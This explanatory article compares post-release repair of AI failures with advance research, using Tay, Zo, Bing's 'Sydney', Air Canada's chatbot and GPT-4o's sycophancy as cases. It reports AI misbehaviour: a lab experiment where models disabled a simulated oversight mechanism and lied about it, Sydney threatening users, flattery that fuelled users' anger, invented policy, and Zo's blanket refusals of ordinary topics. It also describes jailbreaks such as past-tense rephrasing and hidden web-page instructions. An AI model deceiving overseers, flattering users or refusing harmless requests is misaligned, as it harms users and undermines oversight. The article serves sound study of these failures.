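# Repairing AI failures after release versus researching them in advance

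## What it means to repair a failure after release or to research it beforehand

Repairing an artificial intelligence (AI) system after release means changing it once users have seen it fail. Researching a failure beforehand means working out, before anyone is hurt, how and why a system would go wrong. A developer can do both, and the balance between them largely determines whether its staff or its customers find a fault first.

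Suppose an airline's website chatbot tells a customer that she can claim a reduced fare after her trip, though the airline does not allow this. She flies and applies for the refund, but the airline refuses it. After she complains, staff correct the chatbot's answer about that fare. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes a real case in which the airline noted such an error so that it could update its chatbot.

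Another airline might start earlier, by asking why chatbots state false rules. Most current chatbots run on a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text which words are likely to follow which. When a model presents a false statement as fact, researchers call the statement a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to how models learn and how developers grade them.

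The argument about learning begins with a task that looks easier than writing, namely sorting ready-made statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can serve as a sorter: count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues consider a test set that is half true statements and half random false ones, and prove that, roughly,

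rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors.

The exact version subtracts two correction terms, which are small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. So a model that cannot tell true statements of some kind from false ones will also produce false ones. Birthdays are the standard example, because no pattern connects a person to a date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the freshly trained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

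Hallucination then persists partly because of how models are graded. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so developers who train for high scores are in effect training models to guess. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a review of other studies, adds that false wording can become more probable than true wording when the training text states the correct fact rarely or inconsistently.

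Nobody can deduce from other facts about an airline whether its refund deadline is 30 days or 90, just as nobody can deduce a person's birthday. Engineers who knew this would expect the system to invent rules about baggage and rebooking too. They could make it look up the written policy before it answers (retrieval-augmented generation), and they could reward it in training for admitting ignorance. These measures would apply to far more questions than correcting one answer would, but they would probably cost more and aren't guaranteed to work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, lists retrieval among the methods that reduce hallucinations, and concludes that no method can yet ensure the reliability that critical uses require.

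### From training to repair

A developer has several chances to catch the false refund rule, starting long before the customer asks her question. The first stage after gathering data is pre-training, in which the developer feeds billions or trillions of examples into a neural network, a web of simple calculating units, while an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

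An AI model's behaviour depends on billions or trillions of learned numbers, and nobody writes it down as instructions. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. An engineer could read every line of the program without learning how the model will answer a question about refunds, so the practical way to find out is to ask it many times, in many wordings.

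Anticipatory research is work to find, explain or prevent a kind of failure before it causes an incident. Researchers can do it even at this early point. For example, they have shown that filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats.

Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes how a language model behaves towards users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company post-trains its chatbot, ChatGPT. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.) OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model answer prompts, rates the answers, and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The ratings combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and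 safe, and whether users like it. Each major update to ChatGPT involves new post-training. A developer can therefore use post-training before launch to prevent a fault it has studied, and after launch to remove one that users have reported.

The model still has to be turned into a product, possibly by a different company. For example, an airline might build its customer-service chatbot on a model it rents from an AI developer. Part of the product is the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) includes a system prompt for a simulated airline. It assigns the model the role of a customer service agent, requires it to follow company policy, and lists the software tools it can use, including ones for cancelling reservations and changing baggage.

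Tools of this kind turn a chatbot into an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, as well as answering. This matters for repair because an agent that acts on an invented refund rule may cancel a customer's booking before anyone checks the rule, whereas a customer who only reads the rule has at least a chance to check it first.

Only some of the tests run before a launch are release tests, meaning that their results can delay or stop it. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI put each update through sets of test questions, hands-on sessions with its own experts, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. The safety evaluations could block a launch, and they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI was also developing evaluations of hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches.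 It would probably have treated a tendency to invent refund rules as a score to improve. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would start treating hallucination, deception and similar faults of behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

OpenAI's account also shows that research within a company can have no effect on a release. The company's researchers were already studying users' emotional reliance on the model, but the launch process did not yet include that work.

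Release exposes the system to more people and more situations than any test covers. Bengio and colleagues give two examples of problems that tests miss. Researchers found that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense could get around a model's training to refuse it. In another study, language models given extra training to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

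An incident is an event in which a deployed AI system causes harm, or visibly does something its developer did not intend. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses a narrower official definition, which reserves "AI incidents" for actual harms and calls potential dangers "AI hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public collection maintained by human editors, includes cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. It recorded 233 of them in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a survey of the field. The OECD's own monitor, which automatically collects news reports in many languages, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. Incident counts therefore depend heavily on who is counting and how, and they are a poor guide to how often AI systems fail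 per use.

A near miss is a fault that appeared in use or testing but did no serious harm. The two terms overlap, since a public blunder that hurts nobody fits both. If the airline's staff had spotted the false refund rule while testing the chatbot, they would have learned what the complaint taught them without upsetting a customer. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues for routinely studying near misses, workarounds and other weak signals that a system is becoming brittle. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and treats near-miss reporting as one of the choices to make when designing a reporting system for AI.

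A repair, or patch, is any change that a developer makes to a released system in response to a failure. Examples include adding a sentence to the system prompt and doing a new round of post-training. The developer then releases the changed system to users, ideally after running the release tests on it.

### Repair, routine testing and research

Repairing an observed error, testing for known errors and researching unseen failures differ in how much the developer knows at the start, though discussions of AI reliability often treat them as one activity.

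Someone repairing an observed error has a record of a particular case, such as a screenshot of the false refund rule. The repair succeeds if that case stops happening.

Routine testing checks whether a system makes a type of error that developers already know about. *τ²-Bench* (2025), for example, is a published test for AI agents that converse with customers, and one of its settings is an airline. The airline's written policy covers bookings, refunds and compensation. It forbids the agent to give information that neither the user nor the tools have supplied, and requires it to deny requests that violate the policy. A developer can run such a test on every new version and catch an agent that has begun to grant refunds too freely, but the test won't detect a kind of mistake for which nobody has written a task.

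Research on unseen failures has no customer report to start from, and often no agreed description of the error. In one laboratory experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, produced false statements about what they had done. The researchers looked for this behaviour rather than waiting for it to harm a company. The drawback of looking early is that behaviour in a contrived experiment may not carry over to ordinary use.

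In practice these activities overlap. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a middle position, in which developers match each reported error to the general requirement it breaks and then try to fix everything under that requirement, including cases that no one has reported. Its example comes from automated driving. In 2023 a vehicle was in a fatal crash with a parked firetruck that had its lights on. Two years later the same driving system was in a potentially fatal crash with a parked school bus that also had its lights on. Chang and colleagues think the developer had patched the firetruck case without fixing the common cause, a failure to handle public service vehicles that stop in traffic with pedestrians nearby. Their evidence for the patch is thin, since they infer it from the lack of further reports of firetruck crashes, but the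 distinction between patching one case and fixing the common cause is still useful.

For the airline, this would mean treating the refund answer as one example of "answers that contradict written policy" and checking answers about the rest of the policy too. Like a patch, this work would begin with a complaint, but it would also prevent failures no customer has encountered. Chang and colleagues assume that a broad fix is less likely to succeed on any one attempt than a narrow one, so a developer under pressure has some reason to prefer the patch.

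An incident can also start research, or at least give it a purpose. *Persona vectors* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, opens with two public embarrassments: Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared love for users and threatened blackmail in 2023, and xAI's Grok, which for a short time sometimes called itself "MechaHitler". The researchers looked for patterns of activity inside a model that go with traits such as sycophancy, by comparing the model's activity when it displayed a trait with its activity when it did not. They could use the resulting pattern to predict which training data would strengthen the trait before training on it. They demonstrated this on two fairly small open models, which leaves open how useful it is for the largest commercial systems. But the method needs only a description of a trait, so a developer could apply it to one that has never caused an incident.

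Whether research counts as "beforehand" can depend on whose product it is applied to. Kalai and colleagues published their explanation of chatbots' false statements in September 2025, after such statements had already cost people money. The explanation came after the harm for the industry as a whole, but a company that has yet to launch its first chatbot can use it before release.

### Two questions about timing

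One can argue that the reliability customers pay for must come after harm, because customers ask for better products once they have experienced a failure, and companies spend money on what customers ask for. But near misses, release tests and published research all let a company learn of a fault sooner, and a company might pay for that to protect its reputation or win cautious buyers. How much companies actually do this is an empirical question.

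Waiting for a failure before fixing it seems tolerable when the failure is a wrong refund rule, because the loss is small, the airline can pay it back, and the complaint shows exactly what needs fixing. OpenAI likewise maintains that real-world use helps it spot subtle faults, such as changes in tone, that it could not have predicted. Other failures are harder to undo, and with some systems developers cannot repair every copy. They cannot recall an open-weight model, for example, because anyone may have downloaded the learned numbers that make it work.

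Starting early can waste effort on a failure that never occurs or a safeguard that does not work. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. A developer deciding whether to launch now or study the system for another six months faces a similar choice, usually with less time to make it.

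## How Microsoft and Air Canada responded to three chatbot failures

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay in 2016 and Bing's chat mode in 2023. It had tested both before release but had to restrict each within days. Microsoft described its tests in enough detail to compare them with what went wrong. It is unclear how, or whether, Air Canada tested its website chatbot, but a tribunal reconstructed the chatbot's failure almost day by day.

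### Tay, XiaoIce and Zo

Microsoft released Tay, an entertainment chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and Microsoft expected it to improve with more conversations.

Microsoft had reason to be hopeful about Tay, because XiaoIce, a similar chatbot it had released in China in 2014, had some 40 million users by the time Tay appeared. According to *A.I. & Trust*, a teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, users sent XiaoIce an average of about 60 messages a month, and many regarded it as a friend. *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), an apology by Microsoft corporate vice president Peter Lee, describes how staff prepared Tay by building in a lot of filtering, running user studies with diverse groups, and stress-testing it under various conditions.

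Lee's description shows where these preparations fell short. Microsoft designed the stress tests to make talking to Tay a positive experience, a different aim from finding out what a hostile crowd could make it post. XiaoIce's popularity did not answer that question either. Lee called the United States a "radically different cultural environment" and presented Tay as a first attempt to learn whether people there would enjoy such a chatbot. He also said Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse, but not for the one that occurred.

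That abuse began within hours. Harvard's *Tay*, a short case analysis, identifies two weaknesses that hostile users exploited. Tay had a "repeat after me" function that let anyone dictate a post word for word. It also learned from users' tweets, apparently without careful filtering. In an example from Ethics Unwrapped, a user suggested to Tay that Jews had probably carried out the September 11 attacks, and Tay soon posted this as a fact. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reported that Tay also denied the Holocaust. It did so in reply to a question, not by dictation, so removing the repeat function alone would not have made Tay safe.

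Microsoft first tried deleting Tay's worst posts but couldn't keep up, because Tay posted about 6,000 times an hour. Microsoft took Tay offline within about 16 hours of the launch, after it had posted more than 96,000 times.

Lee wrote that Microsoft could not fully predict how people would misuse an AI system "without learning from mistakes", and that good development means trying a system with many people, often in public. This is hard to dispute as a general claim, but it explains Tay less well. Lee called the gap a "critical oversight" and accepted responsibility for not seeing it ahead of time, which makes sense only if somebody could have seen it. Microsoft could have noticed that strangers were able to choose the words that appeared under its name without guessing which slogans they would feed to Tay.

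Microsoft had no known warning about Tay itself, but it had a precedent. By 2012, users in Thailand had taught SimSimi, a chatbot that learned its replies from the public, to swear and to criticise leading politicians. A safer design was also possible. Pandorabots, a company that hosts chatbots, lets them remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor must approve anything a user teaches a chatbot before it repeats it to everyone. Its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, said in Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* that organised trolls had tried several times to corrupt the company's best-known chatbot and failed. Kunze was advertising a product, and human approval would have slowed the rapid learning that Microsoft wanted from Twitter. Still, Microsoft could have weighed fast learning against protection from sabotage before the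 launch.

Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. Tay returned five days later, on 30 March. Microsoft said it had switched the account on by mistake during testing, according to The Star's *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter* (2016). Tay posted about smoking drugs in front of the police and then got stuck in a loop. According to Meyer's *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (2016), it told people several times a second that they were too fast and should rest, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft made the account private and took Tay offline again.

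The repair work caused the second incident, this time without an attacker. Staff were adjusting a chatbot they knew was unsafe while it could still reach its public Twitter account. Testing a copy not connected to Twitter would have prevented the incident, even if the other fixes were unfinished.

Microsoft never brought Tay back. In December 2016 it released a successor, Zo, on the messaging app Kik, where conversations were less public than on Twitter. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reported that Zo turned away political questions, including ones about Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Brexit and Black Lives Matter. VentureBeat's *Microsoft's Zo chatbot refuses to talk politics* found that it also avoided religion and gave no opinion on whether God exists.

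The Quartz reporter talked to Zo on and off for more than a year, until the summer of 2018, and found that single words triggered refusals regardless of context. When she wrote that people sometimes bullied her, Zo sympathised and asked what had happened. When she added that they bullied her for being Muslim, Zo replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. Mentioning a bar mitzvah also triggered a refusal, but mentioning a plan to meet at church did not. Zo presented itself as a friend to teenagers, so the refusals affected some of the people it was supposed to entertain.

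Zo still got into trouble on subjects it was meant to avoid. In 2017 reporters from BuzzFeed News got it to call the Qur'an "very violent" and to comment on the death of Osama bin Laden. Microsoft said that it had corrected the errors, according to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits*. In 2018, shortly after Quartz asked Microsoft about Zo's forbidden words, Zo became somewhat less abrupt about a few of them. Microsoft had applied the lesson of Tay to Zo before release, but it kept correcting Zo after journalists complained.

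### Bing's chat mode and the "Sydney" episode

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, called Tay a "catalyzing event" and said that the company had to solve such problems to avoid similar mistakes (Mollman, 2023, *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*). Microsoft prepared more elaborately for Bing's chat mode, a feature of its search engine that combined OpenAI's language model GPT-4 with web search results.

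According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft and OpenAI began red-team tests on GPT-4 in late summer 2022, with experts deliberately trying to make it produce harmful output. They first tested the model without any added safeguards. Another team later attacked Bing's new features in several rounds, and testers who were not acting as attackers looked for ordinary shortcomings.

People can hold only so many conversations by hand, so Microsoft also automated part of the testing:

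1. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to various kinds of harmful content.
2. A program used the templates to play the part of a user and converse with Bing.
3. GPT-4 labelled the resulting conversations as harmful or not, following guidelines that staff had adapted from those for human labellers. Staff refined the guidelines until the model's labels agreed well with people's.
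4. Microsoft calculated from the labels how well Bing avoided harmful content.

Microsoft published this description two months after the launch, so some refinements may have come after the trouble started. But work on long, changeable conversations had begun earlier. In an interview with Microsoft's research division, a team member recalled realising that Bing would be much harder to test than previous products and that the team would have to extend its methods to "dynamic conversations".

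Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023 for a limited group of users, intending to learn from them. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, said in a company statement that it had planned a gradual release because it expected new challenges. Although limited, the group included people in more than 169 countries.

Some users soon found that Microsoft's Bing chatbot did not behave like the helpful search assistant the company had advertised. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, the chatbot gave its name as Sydney (Microsoft's internal code name for the feature), wrote that it wanted to escape from the search engine, declared its love for him and insisted that he was unhappily married. Another user, who had published some of Bing's hidden instructions, asked the chatbot for its opinion of him. It searched the web,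 found his post and called him a potential threat.

A little over a week after the launch, Microsoft explained what had happened in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about what it had learned so far. Users had given a thumbs-up to 71% of the AI-powered answers, but in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or adopt a tone that Microsoft had not designed. Microsoft suspected that very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone.

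Both causes are plausible given how Bing worked. For every reply, the software sent the model the user's latest message, the recent conversation, the system prompt and the top search results. As a chat grew longer, the model worked from more of the earlier conversation, including any strange replies of its own, which could make its next replies stranger.

On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft announced in another *The new Bing & Edge* post that it would limit chats to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. (A turn is one user question and one reply.) After the fifth turn, the software cleared the conversation and the user had to start a new one. The model stayed the same, but it no longer received the long conversation histories that seemed to cause its odd behaviour. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reported that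 testers noticed Microsoft had also stopped Bing from talking about itself. When users asked about its feelings or about Sydney, it politely declined to continue.

The cap made sense as an emergency measure, because five turns is well below the 15 or so at which the trouble had begun, but it was crude. Microsoft argued that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. These figures don't show how many people had useful chats of intermediate length, and many early users complained that the product had become useless.

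Five days later, Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day and announced a plan for 100 per day, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*. Thurrott's *Microsoft Fiddles with Bing AI Chat Limits Again* quoted the Bing team as saying that it wanted to bring back longer chats and was working on how to do so responsibly. The limits eventually reached 30 turns per session and 300 per day. Thirty turns is about twice the length at which Microsoft had first reported trouble, so by then the company must have been relying mostly on other measures, or on a changed model, to keep long chats civil.

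People could still bring the character back deliberately. One website did so by hiding instructions in invisible text, which Bing read along with the rest of the page. In February 2024, a year after the cap, users again got the chatbot, by then called Copilot, to threaten them and to encourage suicide. Microsoft replied that these users had deliberately bypassed its safety filters and that nobody would see such answers in normal use. If that is right, Microsoft had made the failure much harder to trigger by accident, but the model could still produce it.

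#### Whether Microsoft could have known

After Roose told Scott about his conversation with the chatbot, Scott welcomed the public discussion and said such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". In its post about the first week, Microsoft similarly said that it could not develop such a product solely in the lab. But something very similar to Roose's conversation had already happened.

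On 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and said, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Ben Schmidt, a data scientist who drew attention to the exchange in 2023, said the Microsoft representative who answered seemed to have no idea what was going on. Mollman could not confirm that the quoted replies were authentic, but noted that they resembled those Roose and others received. Microsoft did confirm that it had been testing Sydney, a forerunner of the new Bing, in India since late 2020, and said the tests had informed its work on the preview.

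How clear a warning this was depends partly on which model Gupta was talking to, since an older, unrelated model might misbehave for reasons that had nothing to do with GPT-4. Microsoft has given conflicting answers about which model it was. In a *New York Times* article that the NZ Herald carried in 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. The two companies had a joint safety board to review major models before release. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval, that the board learned of the tests through reports of Bing "acting strangely", and that it did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model, and said that a predecessor of the board had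 approved the early 2023 release.

The *New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft has since reversed its denial and confirmed that GPT-4 was used there, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises the investigation. Nobody has shown that Gupta's own conversation ran on GPT-4, but the date, the name and the behaviour all fit, so the complaint was probably a good preview of what happened in February.

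OpenAI separately cautioned Microsoft early in 2023 against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* article. The wording of the warning is not public. It may have been a general request for more time that didn't mention hostile replies in long chats, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in how its partner used the model. Even so, OpenAI had built the model and thought it needed more training for this use, and Microsoft went ahead.

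This evidence shows that Microsoft could have learned of the problem before launching the product. It doesn't refute Scott's claim about laboratories, since Gupta was an ordinary user outside a laboratory, but that claim is doubtful too. A tester can ask 15 questions in an afternoon, and Microsoft already had a program that could simulate a user in conversations of any length. To catch the fault, staff would have had to run long sessions and score the chatbot's tone. Microsoft's examples of what it measured are attempts to get around safeguards, harmful content, and statements that the search results didn't support.

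Scott's remark is more convincing as a point about where to look for failures. Microsoft had not anticipated such long chats, and it wrote that people were using Bing for "social entertainment" in a way it "didn't fully envision". Users have millions of kinds of conversations, and researchers can reproduce nearly any one of them in a laboratory without learning which ones are worth trying. They can learn that from field tests if someone reads the complaints.

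### Air Canada's wrong answer about bereavement fares

Air Canada's chatbot gave one customer a wrong answer about bereavement fares. On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot told Moffatt that Air Canada offered reduced fares to bereaved relatives, and that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket date. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page stating that customers could not apply after the trip.

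The Civil Resolution Tribunal was never told what kind of system the chatbot was. *A Word of Caution*, an article by lawyers at McMillan, notes that it may have been a simple program that matched keywords to prewritten answers, so the error could have come from a faulty or outdated script. What the airline should have done depends partly on the design. If the answers were prewritten, staff could have read them all and compared them with the policy. If the chatbot composed its own answers, staff could have checked it only by asking it questions. Under either design, a tester who asked about bereavement fares and then followed the link would probably have noticed the contradiction.

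Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, bought two one-way tickets for a total of CA$1,630.36, and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails over the winter. On 5 February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and wrote that Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

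Air Canada acknowledged the error 83 days after Moffatt applied for the refund, but only three days after receiving the screenshot. The airline may not have connected the refund claim with the chatbot until then. The tribunal's decision, issued a year later, does not record whether the airline made the update. Air Canada also refused to pay the refund but offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt turned down.

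Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal, which decided the case on 14 February 2024 under the law of negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, a claimant has to prove five things, and the tribunal found all of them:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a customer.
- The chatbot's statement was inaccurate.
- The airline had been negligent, in that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
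- Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement.
- This reliance had caused a loss, because Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare.

Most of the argument concerned negligence and reliance. Air Canada denied that it could be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that customers have no reason to trust one part of a website more than another, or to check them against each other.

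Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff but did not supply the relevant passage or any evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. Rivers therefore accepted the estimate of about $380 per flight that an employee had given Moffatt by telephone. With taxes and charges, the two flights should have cost $979.48, so Moffatt's loss was $650.88. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02.

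A sum of that size is unlikely to change an airline's testing budget by itself, but the ruling's reasoning applies to every company with a chatbot. McMillan's lawyers advised companies to test chatbots carefully before using them and to consider whether a simpler, scripted one would do. Moffatt had asked for money, and the ruling required only payment. It did not require Air Canada to change what the chatbot told later bereaved customers.

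### Whether correction came only after harm

People often cite these cases as evidence that companies fix AI systems only once somebody has suffered. The dates mostly bear this out.

| Case | First known warning | Public failure | First repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | None about Tay itself | 23 March 2016 | Shutdown within about 16 hours |
| Bing's chat mode | 23 November 2022, complaint from India | February 2023, within days of the launch on the 7th | 17 February 2023, limits on turns |
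| Air Canada | 5 February 2023, customer's screenshot | 11 November 2022, wrong advice to a customer | 8 February 2023, note to update the chatbot; no confirmed change |

In all three cases, the company's first known response to the fault came after the public had encountered it. The harms were abusive posts that anyone on Twitter could read, a few unsettling conversations, and a loss of several hundred dollars. One could argue that Bing's first incident was Gupta's conversation, in which case Microsoft introduced a cap 86 days after the first incident but only ten days after the launch, when journalists were among the users. Publicity is the obvious explanation for the difference, but Microsoft also had far more to go on in February than a single forum complaint, which is easy to miss.

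The companies' responses only weakly support the claim that these failures were corrected. Microsoft withdrew Tay instead of correcting it, and Tay's successor tried to avoid dangerous subjects but sometimes failed. Microsoft's cap on the length of Bing chats kept most users from encountering the fault but didn't remove it from the model. Air Canada made a note of its chatbot's error.

Microsoft also tried to prevent failures before release. It built filters into Tay and used the early tests of GPT-4 to design safeguards for Bing. Those measures may well have prevented other failures, which nobody would have heard about. Three notorious cases cannot show how often prevention works, since they became notorious because it failed.

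The missing test is also easier to identify after a failure than to pick out beforehand from thousands of candidates. This is a fairly good excuse for Bing, up to the day Gupta complained, and a weaker one for Tay, whose repeat function was obviously open to abuse. It hardly excuses Air Canada, whose chatbot contradicted a page it linked to.

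## Why OpenAI's release tests missed flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within two days, user complaints had helped persuade the company that the update was a mistake, because it had made the model absurdly flattering. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model answered that the idea "has potential". It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This was more worrying than the flattery, since some 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, some of them for deeply personal advice.

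OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update on a sample of its customers before launch, and they liked it. Microsoft and Air Canada, by contrast, were slow to learn what their customers were experiencing.

### How training came to reward flattery

The ratings that OpenAI uses in post-training combine several scores, known as reward signals. The weight given to each signal matters as much as the signal itself, because training pushes the model towards whatever raises the total.

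The April update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

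OpenAI did not give the weights in its account, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user proposes a bad business plan, and the model could answer candidly or flatter the user.

| Answer | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 10% | Total if thumbs count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

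The primary signal always scores the candid answer higher. But once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight, the flattering answer gets the higher total and training makes flattery more likely, even if nobody at the company wants this.

Other accounts agree on the broad cause. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement on the episode, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. None of these accounts describes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed.

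ChatGPT's memory, which stores information about a user, may also have contributed. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later research makes a broad effect more plausible. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages written for invented users, with or without a profile of the user placed just before the message. Adding the profile raised by about 7 percentage points the rate at which models agreed with claims they should have corrected or qualified.

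### What the review found

OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions of the update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company narrowed these to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests, then tried them on some users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

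The offline evaluations, OpenAI's sets of test questions, also generally looked good. They covered areas including mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI was still developing such a test, and its competitor Anthropic had had one since 2022.

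The only warning in the review came from testers who talked to the model, some of whom said it felt slightly off. OpenAI calls these conversations "vibe checks" and uses them to catch problems that automated tests and user trials might miss.

Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to prolong conversations. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, some of OpenAI's staff had identified the problem before the launch, but the company had no measurement of it to weigh against the favourable test results.

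OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". It held the vibe checks to find what its other tests overlooked, so good results on those other tests were a poor reason to discount the vibe checks. The decision is still somewhat understandable, since a company that stopped every launch over somebody's misgivings would release very little.

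### Why a trial of approval cannot detect a fault that users like

In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to some users and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. These measures work well for a fault that annoys people, such as slow or muddled answers. If people enjoy the fault, though, it raises the same figures as a real improvement would. A larger trial would only measure the misleading increase more precisely.

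The trial also reused a measure from training. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups, then counted thumbs-ups to judge whether the model was better. A good result showed that the model had learned to earn thumbs-ups, but not that OpenAI was right to reward them.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that recorded only quality ratings, trust and return visits would have picked the sycophantic version.

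People do not always prefer flattery, however. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people had chosen between answers from language models. People chose the more validating answer in a larger share of comparisons than the less validating one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were more common than either choice. These results only weakly support the idea that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

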